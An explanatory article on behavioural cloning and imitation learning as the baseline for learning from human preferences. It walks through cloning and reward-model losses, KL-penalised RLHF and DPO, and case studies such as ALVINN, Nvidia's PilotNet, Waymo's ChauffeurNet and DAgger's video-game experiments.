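# Imitation learning and behavioural cloning as a baseline for learning from preferences

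## Demonstrations, comparisons and how a model learns from each

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model to perform a task by copying recorded behaviour. Somebody who can already do the task performs it while a computer logs each situation and what the person did. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the model to predict the person's action from the situation. Engineers have used it on vehicles, video games and robot arms. Developers also use it to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that replies to questions.

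A model can also learn from people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, and training pushes the model towards what people tend to pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI credited when it announced ChatGPT. (Reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward.) RLHF nearly always starts from a model already trained by behavioural cloning, so finding out what the judgements add requires knowing how well the model performs with cloning alone.

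The two methods need different data. A demonstration is a record of a person or program, called the demonstrator, doing a task. A comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a student's question about how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a good reply, which advises the student to acknowledge the delay and give a reason, and provides a polite draft with a new deadline. The comparison pairs that reply with a rude one, which tells the student to say they were busy and the professor will have to cope, and adds a label marking the polite reply as better.

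### Situations, actions and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and a heater in a cold room can illustrate it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that aims for 70°F. The same example illustrates imitation if a person, rather than a thermostat, operates the switch.

When a person controls a room's heater, the situation, or state, is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. A policy is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. An orderly person might turn the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and 0 otherwise, while a distracted person might turn it on with probability 0.8 at 65°F. After each action, the room warms or cools at a rate determined by physics, which produces a new state. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory,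 and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, written T. One decision a minute for an hour gives T = 60.

Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, which in Lambert's example is 1 point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Behavioural cloning doesn't need a reward, so it can learn from a log of an evening's switching even though the log doesn't record that the target was 70°F.

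The same terms apply to text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train language models after the initial training on web text, treats the model as a policy that picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

| Term | Heating a room | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Situation (state) | the current temperature | the question plus the text so far |
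| Action | heater on or off | the next token |
| Policy | the probability of "on" at each temperature | the probability of each possible next token |
| Trajectory | an hour of readings and switchings | the finished answer |
| Horizon T | 60 | the number of tokens in the answer |

When a language model adds a token, the next situation is the old text plus that token. In a physical task, outside factors such as the weather also affect what comes next. In both cases, the policy's own actions affect which situations it meets later. A behavioural clone is trained on the situations the demonstrator met, so if it drifts into others, one mistake can lead to more. This problem is known as compounding error.

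### The cloning loss

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. For one recorded decision, the behavioural cloning loss is

loss = −log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is the action the demonstrator took, and π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to that action. The logarithm is the natural one. If the person turned the heater on at 65°F and the policy gave "on" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. At 0.9 it falls to 0.11, and at 1 it would be zero. Confident disagreement is expensive: a policy that gave the recorded action a probability of 0.01 would incur a loss of 4.61. Training averages the loss over all the recorded decisions, changes the network's weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the average, and repeats.

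Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning, with the situations as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels. The training loss doesn't depend on what happens to the room afterwards, so failing to match the demonstrator's action at a harmless moment adds as much to the loss as failing to match it when the pipes are about to freeze.

The loss also determines what a policy learns from an inconsistent demonstrator. Suppose the person turned the heater on in eight of ten readings of 65°F and forgot in the other two. A policy that answers "on" with probability 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 on those readings. A policy that answers "on" with probability 0.99 makes the sensible choice more often, but its average loss is 0.93 because its loss is 4.61 on each lapse. The quality of the demonstrations therefore matters a good deal, since the clone with the lowest average loss reproduces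 the lapses at the rate at which they occurred.

Zeng and colleagues express the same fact using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when the two match. Minimising the cloning loss has the same solution as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the learner's. In this direction, the divergence penalises leaving out something the demonstrator did far more than adding something the demonstrator would not have done. A clone that cannot match the demonstrator exactly therefore tends to spread its probability widely enough to cover everything in the data.

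### Fine-tuning a language model is cloning

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The data are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. For example, the prompt might be "Where is the capital of the US?" and the demonstrated answer "Washington, DC". Suppose the tokeniser splits this answer into three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 in turn. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.05, which add up to 0.38. This total equals minus the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, which is the product of the three probabilities, about 0.68.

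Papers write the cloning objective in two equivalent ways. *Select and Improve* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, defines supervised fine-tuning as maximising the summed log-probability of whole responses. It notes that for sequences of tokens this is the standard token-by-token cross-entropy, which is another name for the cloning loss.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss as pretraining, but Lambert explains that the data and some of the settings differ. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. They also use a learning rate usually ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining, to preserve much of what the model has already learned.

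The demonstrator need not be human. Small sets of human-written answers gave state-of-the-art results soon after ChatGPT appeared, but according to Lambert, large sets written by other language models now work best on most tasks. A model fine-tuned on those sets learns to imitate another model, using the same loss as with human-written answers.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Learning from comparisons begins with sampling two outputs for the same prompt. A person then reads both and picks one. Both outputs can come from one language model, because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities, or they can come from different models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma,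 GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred GPT-4's answer.

One such choice covers one pair of outputs. To get a verdict on outputs that nobody has read, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. They usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that produces the score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. If the two outputs have scores r₁ and r₂,

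P(first preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives the first output a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A score therefore shows only how an output compares with other answers to the same prompt, all of which may be bad.

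The loss for fitting the reward model is minus the log of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first output and 1.31 if they picked the second. Zeng and colleagues point out that this loss and the cloning loss are both maximum-likelihood fits to human choices. Cloning imitates a person's choice of what to do, and a reward model can be seen as imitating a judge's choice of which output to prefer.

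The formula assumes that a single scale underlies all the choices, but a group can violate this assumption even when each person is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three judges rank three answers. The first ranks them C, A, B; the second B, C, A; and the third A, B, C. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Liu and colleagues treat such differences between judges as a question about the model's target as much as a statistical problem, because somebody has to decide before fitting the model whether it should represent an average person, a subgroup or each individual.

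### Training against the score without leaving the clone behind

Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring outputs and lowers that of low-scoring ones. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Practitioners generally treat the whole answer as one action with one score during reinforcement learning, so the horizon is 1, whereas the same answer counted as hundreds of actions during fine-tuning. This difference can make statements about horizons in language models confusing.

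The reward model is only an approximation to what people want, fitted on a limited set of outputs. A policy that chases the score without restraint can end up with strange text that scores well and that nobody likes, which is over-optimisation. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. Training maximises

average score − β × KL(trained policy ‖ cloned policy)

The KL term is the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for an output to the cloned policy's, averaged over outputs sampled from the trained policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the cloned policy. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the clone, even when moving further away would raise the score.

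This objective has an exact theoretical solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the clone multiplied by e^(score/β). If the clone gives 50% probability to each of two answers, which score 2 and 1, the better answer rises to 73% at β = 1, to 88% at β = 0.5, and only to 52% at β = 10. If the clone gives the better answer just 1%, it rises to 2.7% at β = 1. An answer with zero probability under the clone stays at zero for every β, however high its score, so the comparisons can only reweight answers that the clone could already produce.

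Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges that solution to express the score in terms of the policy. If the best policy is the clone reweighted by the score, then each output's log-probability rises during training by some amount relative to the clone, and the score difference between two outputs is β times the difference between their rises. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the clone, so the policy can be trained directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

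In its usual form, DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and gives up sampling from the policy during training. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which the clone gives answers A and B equal probability and C none, and the data contain only a preference for A over B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B has probability zero, even if most of the freed probability goes to C, an answer nobody expressed an opinion on. They conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a model. Liu and colleagues are less categorical. They think a separate reward model helps when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions behind the formula fail, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy network can represent people's preferences well.

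### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer a reward from demonstrations. Given the heater log, it would try to infer that the person wants about 70°F, then train a policy to achieve that. If someone installs a stronger heater, a clone keeps switching it as it did the old one, whereas a policy trained on the inferred reward can, in principle, adapt. For language models, Zeng and colleagues describe a procedure that alternates between adjusting the reward so that the demonstrations score above the policy's own outputs and training the policy against that reward. This is close to learning from comparisons in which the demonstration always wins, which is only reasonable if the demonstrations are good. The procedure requires two nested optimisations, whereas cloning requires one. Lambert notes that researchers often treat inverse reinforcement learning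 and reward modelling from comparisons as separate fields, despite their similarity.

### Doing against judging

A person can judge which of two attempts is better without being able to do the task, as a demonstrator must. Liu and colleagues argue that for many prompts judging is also much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, citing qualities such as politeness, harmlessness or creativity, for which there is no single correct answer to copy. Zeng and colleagues add that demonstrations typically cost more to collect. The cloning loss is lowest when the learner matches the demonstrator, but a policy trained against a score based on these judgements can move towards outputs better than any the demonstrator wrote, provided the score rates them accurately. Comparisons also include bad examples, so they train the model on what to avoid, which a set of good answers shows only by omission.

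Comparisons, however, carry less information than demonstrations. A demonstrated answer of 200 tokens supplies 200 labelled decisions, while a choice between two answers of that length supplies at most one bit and doesn't indicate which sentence decided it. A judge can also choose only among the outputs offered, so if the policy never produces a good answer, the judge cannot select one. Zhao and colleagues build much of their survey on this distinction. They use "support expansion" for cases where outside text brings in behaviour that the model would not reliably produce alone, and "policy reshaping" for shifting probability among things the model already does. They consider preference training on a fixed dataset to be mostly policy reshaping, but they allow that the two categories overlap and that supervised fine-tuning can do either.

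Although comparisons are easy to collect, training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning takes more computation, time and care than fine-tuning on demonstrations. Lambert also lists side effects, such as a bias towards long answers.

### Why cloning is the baseline

Cloning comes first in the usual pipeline for a practical reason. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Asking people to compare outputs like that would waste their time. The canonical recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, therefore has three stages:

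1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on demonstrations.
2. Collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them.
3. Train the fine-tuned model against the reward model, with the KL penalty.

The cloned model is used in every later stage. It commonly generates the outputs that people compare, the reward model is usually initialized from it, and it is the fixed reference from which the penalty measures distance.

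By 2026 the pipeline had grown well beyond three stages. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that combine fine-tuning and preference training with reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, which can test a mathematical answer or run code without a reward model. These systems also include later stages in which one model learns from another. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes a recipe in which developers fine-tune a general model, train specialist versions of it for separate domains with more fine-tuning and a lot of reinforcement learning, and then train a single final model with guidance from the specialists. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Practice varies widely between laboratories, and some run several rounds of reinforcement learning before merging any models.

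Developers can depart from the usual order of cloning first and reinforcement learning second. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero purely on rule-based rewards, and the model tended to mix languages in its answers. For R1, the company went back to starting with fine-tuning, using filtered samples of R1-Zero's reasoning. Midway through the pipeline, after a long run of reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by the model from that run. This second round was cloning with an earlier version of the model as the demonstrator.

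The cloned model is also a baseline in the sense that it is what developers would have if they stopped after this stage. A popular slogan in 2023 was that instruction tuning, meaning fine-tuning on demonstrations, was enough. The paper on a model called LIMA argued that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, so a fairly small set of examples is enough to teach it the right format. Lambert, who has built many models with RLHF, thinks the evidence has gone against this view. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model's style substantially and improve its results on a narrow set of tests, but says the gains often fail to carry over to harder abilities.

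The simplest way to compare a clone with a model that has had further training is to ask people which model's output they prefer. The model with further training usually wins, but more human labour and computation have gone into it, and the comparisons used to train it may have come from better-informed people than the demonstrations did. A win shows that the extra stage helped, but not that it helped more than spending the same money on further or better demonstrations would have. Testing that requires a clone that received the same budget.

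## A van that learned to steer by watching its driver

Between 1988 and 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a converted Chevy van, the Navlab, along roads using camera images. Papers on self-driving cars still cite ALVINN as a predecessor. Pomerleau saw early why a network that only copies a good driver would leave the road, and he found a remedy that worked for lane keeping.

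The first ALVINN learned to steer from computer-drawn road scenes rather than by imitating a driver. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* describes training it on 1,200 of these scenes, each labelled with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. However, drawing the scenes took about six hours of computer time, and they did not always resemble the real road. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on drawn roads straighter than the test road failed at a sharp curve. Multi-lane and off-road driving would have needed far more elaborate drawings.

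### Five minutes of watching

The next version learned from a person at the wheel. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network much smaller than the first. Its input was a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers. These fed five hidden units, which combined pixels into patterns useful for steering, and the hidden units fed 30 output units arranged from sharp left to sharp right. The network had about 5,000 connections.

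The training target was a hill of activity across the output units, centred on the direction in which the person was steering. A unit at distance d from that direction had the target

target = e^(−d²/10)

so the unit at the centre aimed for 1, its neighbours for 0.90 and the next pair for 0.67. To steer, the computer found the most active unit and took the centre of mass of the hill around it, which could fall between two units. Two slightly different views of the road then called for slightly different outputs, which made the task easier to learn than picking one unit out of 30.

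A person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the computer repeatedly took an image, recorded the steering and adjusted the network. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes, the network could steer along stretches of the road it had never seen, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and they drove the van for up to half a mile before reaching a dead end or a difficult junction.

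### What a good driver never shows

Pomerleau expected plain copying to fail in two ways. First, a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording has no views from the edge or examples of steering back. The network's small errors would eventually take the van to the edge, and the network would not have learned how to recover. In the worst case, such compounding error makes the total loss grow with the square of the number of steps. Second, the network could forget what it had learned about curves if it kept adjusting to similar images from a long straight stretch, all labelled "straight ahead".

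Pomerleau's software supplied the missing recoveries by making 14 altered copies of every camera image. Each copy showed the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointed up to six degrees off course. The software also changed each copy's steering label to the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. Suppose the driver was heading straight towards a point 10 metres away. In a copy that places the van one metre too far right, that point lies 10 metres ahead and one metre to the left. The arc that reaches it has a radius of (10² + 1²)/(2 × 1), or about 50 metres, so the label becomes a gentle left turn.

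To prevent forgetting, the computer trained on a buffer of 200 examples. In each round, the original image and its 14 copies replaced 15 old examples with similar steering directions. On a straight road, new examples of driving straight therefore replaced old ones, and the examples of curves stayed in the buffer. *Efficient Training* describes a variant that removed the ten examples the network fitted best and five at random. Without the random removals, examples of the driver's brief steering mistakes would have accumulated, because the network could not fit them.

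This remedy requires software that knows the camera's position and angle relative to the ground, so that it can redraw the view, and a formula for the right correction. The driver supplied only one label in 15, and the formula gave the rest. Over 50 rounds, about 50 real images became 750 training examples. Lane keeping allows this because the right position on the road is easy to specify, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for how to continue an essay after a bad sentence.

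### The ditch and the brake light

Pomerleau once trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it had been trained, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. When he examined the hidden units, he found only weak detectors for the road. The network had relied mostly on the position of the ditch, which was on the left during the return trip. He concluded that training drives must be varied enough to keep the network from learning such accidental associations.

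de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave a general account of this kind of failure. A cloned policy suffers from causal confusion, which they also call causal misidentification, when it fails because it treats something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action as the cause of it. They imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking from the light. Left to drive by itself, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. The network with less information drives better.

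Testing the clone on more recordings from the same driver doesn't reveal the fault, because the brake light and the braking occur together there too. They stop occurring together only when the learner takes over. The ditch case is slightly different, because the ditch changed sides when the van turned round, while the brake light goes dark because of the learner's own behaviour.

A policy's last action can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds and a camera takes ten images a second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong on two of the 600 images, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends. It would be 99.7% accurate on a recording, but it would never brake when driving because it would have no earlier braking to repeat.

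De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games, where it appeared as a number on the screen. The clones with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that could see its last action predicted unseen expert moves better and played worse. They also reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's recent path:

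| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The margins on the collision counts are wide, but all three measures of driving favour the policy that predicted the demonstrator less well.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then finding the right subset by experiment. The experiment can be trial runs scored by reward, or questions to the expert about situations where the candidate policies disagree. Tens of trial runs were enough on two simple control tasks, but asking the expert did not help on the Atari games. Both kinds of experiment need information that the recordings lack. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses a record of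 where the human was looking to direct the clone's attention. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone, but assumes in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue.

Learning from comparisons doesn't remove the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which rewards learned from pairwise preferences showed the same confusion, even with many preferences.

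### Side cameras and staged mistakes

A quarter of a century after ALVINN, Nvidia used the same method with a far larger network. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, mounted three cameras behind a windshield. The left and right cameras recorded what the centre camera would see if the car had drifted, and software generated further shifts and rotations by assuming the ground was flat. The team labelled each altered image with the steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. After training on about 72 hours of driving data, the system steered the car about 98% of the time on a typical local trip, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team's simulator assumed, the driver took over about once every five minutes.

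*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a retrospective by the same group, describes an early trial that shows how specific the recovery data must be. The team trained a small wheeled robot on images that included sideways shifts but no rotations, and it followed a path for a few tens of metres before drifting off. After they added rotated images, it stayed on the path.

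Synthetic corrections can also cause causal confusion. In 2019 the team's scores in simulation kept rising while the car became less stable on real roads. The simulator redrew recorded video from the simulated car's position, using the same flat-ground method that had produced the training images. That method distorts anything standing above the ground, and the network had learned to steer towards the path where the distortions were smallest, which was the path the human had driven. One clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly in simulation whenever the recorded driver had done so.

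To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, once keeping left in the lane and once keeping right, and checked whether the network's output shifted with the driver's position. A score of 0% meant that the driver's position had no effect on the output, and 100% meant that the output followed it completely. Networks trained on the driver's path often scored above 50%. The team then trained on lane centres marked by people. Because the driver wandered randomly within the lane, the distortions no longer predicted the right answer, and the scores fell below 5%. By mid-2020 the best version averaged about 500 km of highway between takeovers, an improvement that came partly from no longer using the driver's path as the target.

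Waymo took the idea beyond lane keeping. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 30 million examples of expert driving, or some 60 days at the wheel, with the surroundings redrawn as a simple map seen from above. Plain cloning still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. They made three additions:

- They bent recorded paths by up to half a metre and 60 degrees, then had the path return smoothly to its original end. Some bent paths ran into other cars or off the road.
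- They added losses for overlapping with another object or leaving the road, since the recordings contained no crashes to learn from.
- They hid the car's past motion in half the examples. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when it saw that it was already slowing down.

The clone that had only the hidden-motion fix never recovered in 20 simulated starts away from the lane centre. With bent paths added, it recovered in half of them, and versions that also had the new losses and put less weight on imitation recovered every time. The final model still hit the parked car in 10% of trials, though it may have been impossible to pass the car safely in some of them. The other versions hit it about half the time. The plain clone predicted the human's path more accurately than the final model did, so low prediction error on recorded driving is poor evidence that a policy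 can drive.

### Training on the policy's own drives

By 2025 researchers could reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from wherever the learner went, without assuming flat ground. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cloned a policy from 2,000 hours of human driving, then trained it further in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense, risky traffic. The reward penalised collisions and straying from the human's path. On 337 unseen scenes, the collision ratio was 0.229 when the extra training used only imitation, 0.143 with only reinforcement learning, and 0.089 with four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation. Imitation also kept the driving closer to the human's path. The other cars replayed their recorded movements whatever the policy did, so the results don't show how well the policy would drive among people who react to it.

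Training a camera-based driving model by trial and error takes a lot of computation because it requires rendering camera images. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation by first training a separate teacher with reinforcement learning on maps and boxes, which need no rendering. The camera-based student then drives in reconstructed scenes, and the teacher supplies a path from each situation the student reaches. This approach descends from an algorithm called DAgger. The table gives results on 441 unseen scenes for two existing models. "Error" is the average distance from the human's path over three seconds, measured on recorded situations.

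| Model and further training | Scene score | Error | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6, none | 26.5% | 4.34 m | 10.2% |
| LTFv6, more cloning | 12.8% | 0.60 m | 26.0% |
| LTFv6, OPTED | 41.8% | 1.67 m | 23.4% |
| VaVAM, none | 3.9% | 6.78 m | 18.6% |
| VaVAM, more cloning | 25.2% | 4.43 m | 12.8% |
| VaVAM, OPTED | 37.1% | 6.20 m | 13.5% |

More cloning made LTFv6 far better at predicting the human driver but halved its driving score. It helped VaVAM a great deal, so anyone comparing only against the untrained VaVAM would have credited the teacher with gains that cloning could mostly deliver. OPTED had the best score for both models, but it more than doubled LTFv6's at-fault collisions, a serious drawback for a method meant to make driving safer. Alpamayo 1.5, a large model that Da Col and colleagues include for reference, scored 55.2% with 4.8% at-fault collisions, but it took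 940 milliseconds per planning step, compared with 23 for LTFv6.

*TerraTransfer* (2026) learns from a teacher trained by self-play instead of from expert demonstrations. It scored 0.490 on a simulated benchmark, 0.130 higher than the best imitation-trained system, although it often drove too cautiously to finish the route.

A policy's own drives are only useful if somebody can say what it should have done, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) warns that these corrections can be noisy. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) gets its corrections from an expert program, so the method depends on the CARLA driving simulator. *Lao Siji* (2026) starts from the model shipped with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When that model drives on its own output, its planned speed gradually falls towards zero. If the car lags with nothing to yield to, the training target brings it back to the speed of the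 human driver or the surrounding traffic. This rule comes from the engineers, as Pomerleau's steering formula did.

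## Two video games where more demonstrations did not help

Most tasks have no equivalent of Pomerleau's steering formula, but the demonstrator can often tell the learner what to do once it has gone wrong. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). They tested it on two video games where cloning stopped improving even when they added more expert play.

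### Falling off a track in space

Super Tux Kart is a racing game like Mario Kart. The kart moved at a fixed speed around Star Track, a course that floats in space. If the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. A human expert steered with a joystick, and the computer recorded the joystick's position as a number between −1 and 1. The learner was a very simple policy. Five times a second, it shrank the screen image to 25 by 19 pixels, multiplied each colour value by a weight and added up the results to get a steering command.

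One lap took about 200 seconds and supplied about 1,000 labelled decisions. Ross and colleagues ran DAgger for 20 rounds of one lap each and compared it with clones trained on growing numbers of expert laps. The clones fell off the track just as often when trained on more laps. Bagnell's tutorial on the field, *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), reports three to four falls per lap. The expert's laps were nearly all alike, so later laps added hardly any new views.

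Bagnell rules out two more familiar explanations. The clone's error on recordings held back from training was close to its training error, so it had not merely memorised the training data. A weighted sum of pixels was also adequate for the task, because DAgger trained the same kind of controller, which almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. SMILe, an earlier algorithm that also trains on the learner's own driving, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

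### Mario against the wall

In Super Mario Bros., the player runs and jumps through a stage while avoiding enemies and gaps. The expert this time was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which could simulate the exact result of each button press. The learner received 14 yes-or-no features, such as the type of ground or enemy, for each cell of a 22 by 22 grid around Mario in each of the last four images. Together with Mario's condition and his last six actions, that made 27,152 inputs. Four linear classifiers decided five times a second whether to press left, right, jump and speed.

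Each round added 5,000 labelled decisions, about as many as in 33 completed stages, for a total of 100,000 over 20 rounds. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got before he died, finished or ran out of time on randomly generated easy stages, which averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units in length. Again the clone's performance stagnated as the expert data grew. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle instead of jumping over it. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of how to get free when right beside one.

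De Haan and colleagues found that clones can learn to repeat their last action, so the six past actions in the input may have made the problem worse, but the experiment did not separate the two causes. DAgger's policies got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labelled those situations, and later policies learned to jump free. The best version averaged 3,030 units, about 70% of a stage.

### How one mistake becomes many

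Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already shown how badly cloning can do in the worst case. They assumed that each step of a task carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and that the clone picks a different action from the expert in a fraction e of the situations the expert meets. Under these assumptions, they bounded how much the clone's total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's.

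As long as the clone has agreed with the expert at every step so far, it is still in the kind of situation that the expert meets, so its chance of a mistake is the one measured on the recordings. Over T steps, the chances of a first mistake add up to at most eT. After that mistake, the clone may be somewhere the recordings never went, and its measured error rate no longer limits what it does. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 on every step, which comes to at most T. Therefore

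extra cost ≤ eT × T = eT²

If a mistake had no effect on later steps, as when a program labels unrelated photographs, the expected number of mistakes would be only eT.

Suppose e = 0.001, so that the clone agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, and suppose its first mistake leaves it lost for good. Step t is then lost unless the first t decisions were all right, so it is lost with probability 1 − 0.999^t. Summing these probabilities over all steps of the task gives the expected number of lost steps.

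| Steps T | Lost for good after the first mistake | Each mistake costs one step | Bound eT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. At 1,000 steps, the length of a lap in Super Tux Kart, the lost clone wastes over a third of its steps. The bound no longer rules anything out at that length, because a clone cannot lose more than 1,000 steps in a 1,000-step task.

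The expected loss of the clone in the table is about half the bound because its mistakes are spread evenly over the task. A clone that errs on the first step with probability eT, and makes no other mistakes on the expert's path, has the same average error rate of e. If it never recovers from that first mistake, its expected loss is eT × T, which equals the bound. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as input to the next. With e = 0.001, his formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, close to the values in the table.

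The damage depends on how long a mistake lasts. Super Tux Kart puts the kart back on the track after each mistake, whereas Mario can stay at the wall until the time runs out. Bagnell recommends reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time one mistake can keep causing others, which may be much shorter than the task. The bound also describes the worst case, not how a typical clone will behave. Later theory has revised the conditions for the quadratic growth.

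In a third experiment by Ross and colleagues, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right without the previous letter, 83.6% with cloning, where the previous letter was always correct during training, and 85.5% with DAgger. Wrong guesses hurt cloning much less here than in the games because they corrupt only a small part of the next input and leave the image of the next letter unaffected.

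### Handing over control a little at a time

Training on situations the learner produces would remove the mismatch. Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that do this by gradually handing control from the expert to the learner. One, forward training, fits a separate policy for each step. The expert demonstrates the first decision, and the computer trains a policy for it. That policy then makes the first decision while the expert demonstrates the second, and so on to the end. Each policy is therefore trained on the kind of situations it will face in use, including those caused by earlier policies' mistakes. However, a lap of Super Tux Kart would need about 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

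SMILe (stochastic mixing iterative learning) needs fewer rounds because it uses a mixture of policies that can act at any step. The mixture starts as the expert alone. In each round, SMILe trains a new policy to imitate the expert in the situations that the current mixture reaches, then transfers some probability from the expert to the new policy. In both games, the new policy received 10% in the first round, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third, and so on. After 20 rounds, the expert still made 12% of the decisions. The algorithm then drops the expert and scales up the other policies' probabilities.

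These proportions explain much of why the kart falls twice per lap. The oldest policy in the mixture is a plain clone, trained only on the expert's own driving. After the rescaling it makes 11% of the decisions, while the newest and best-informed policy makes less than 2%. At five decisions a second, the plain clone steers the kart about once every two seconds. Ross and colleagues partly attribute SMILe's falls to the mixture's randomness, which sometimes results in a bad action.

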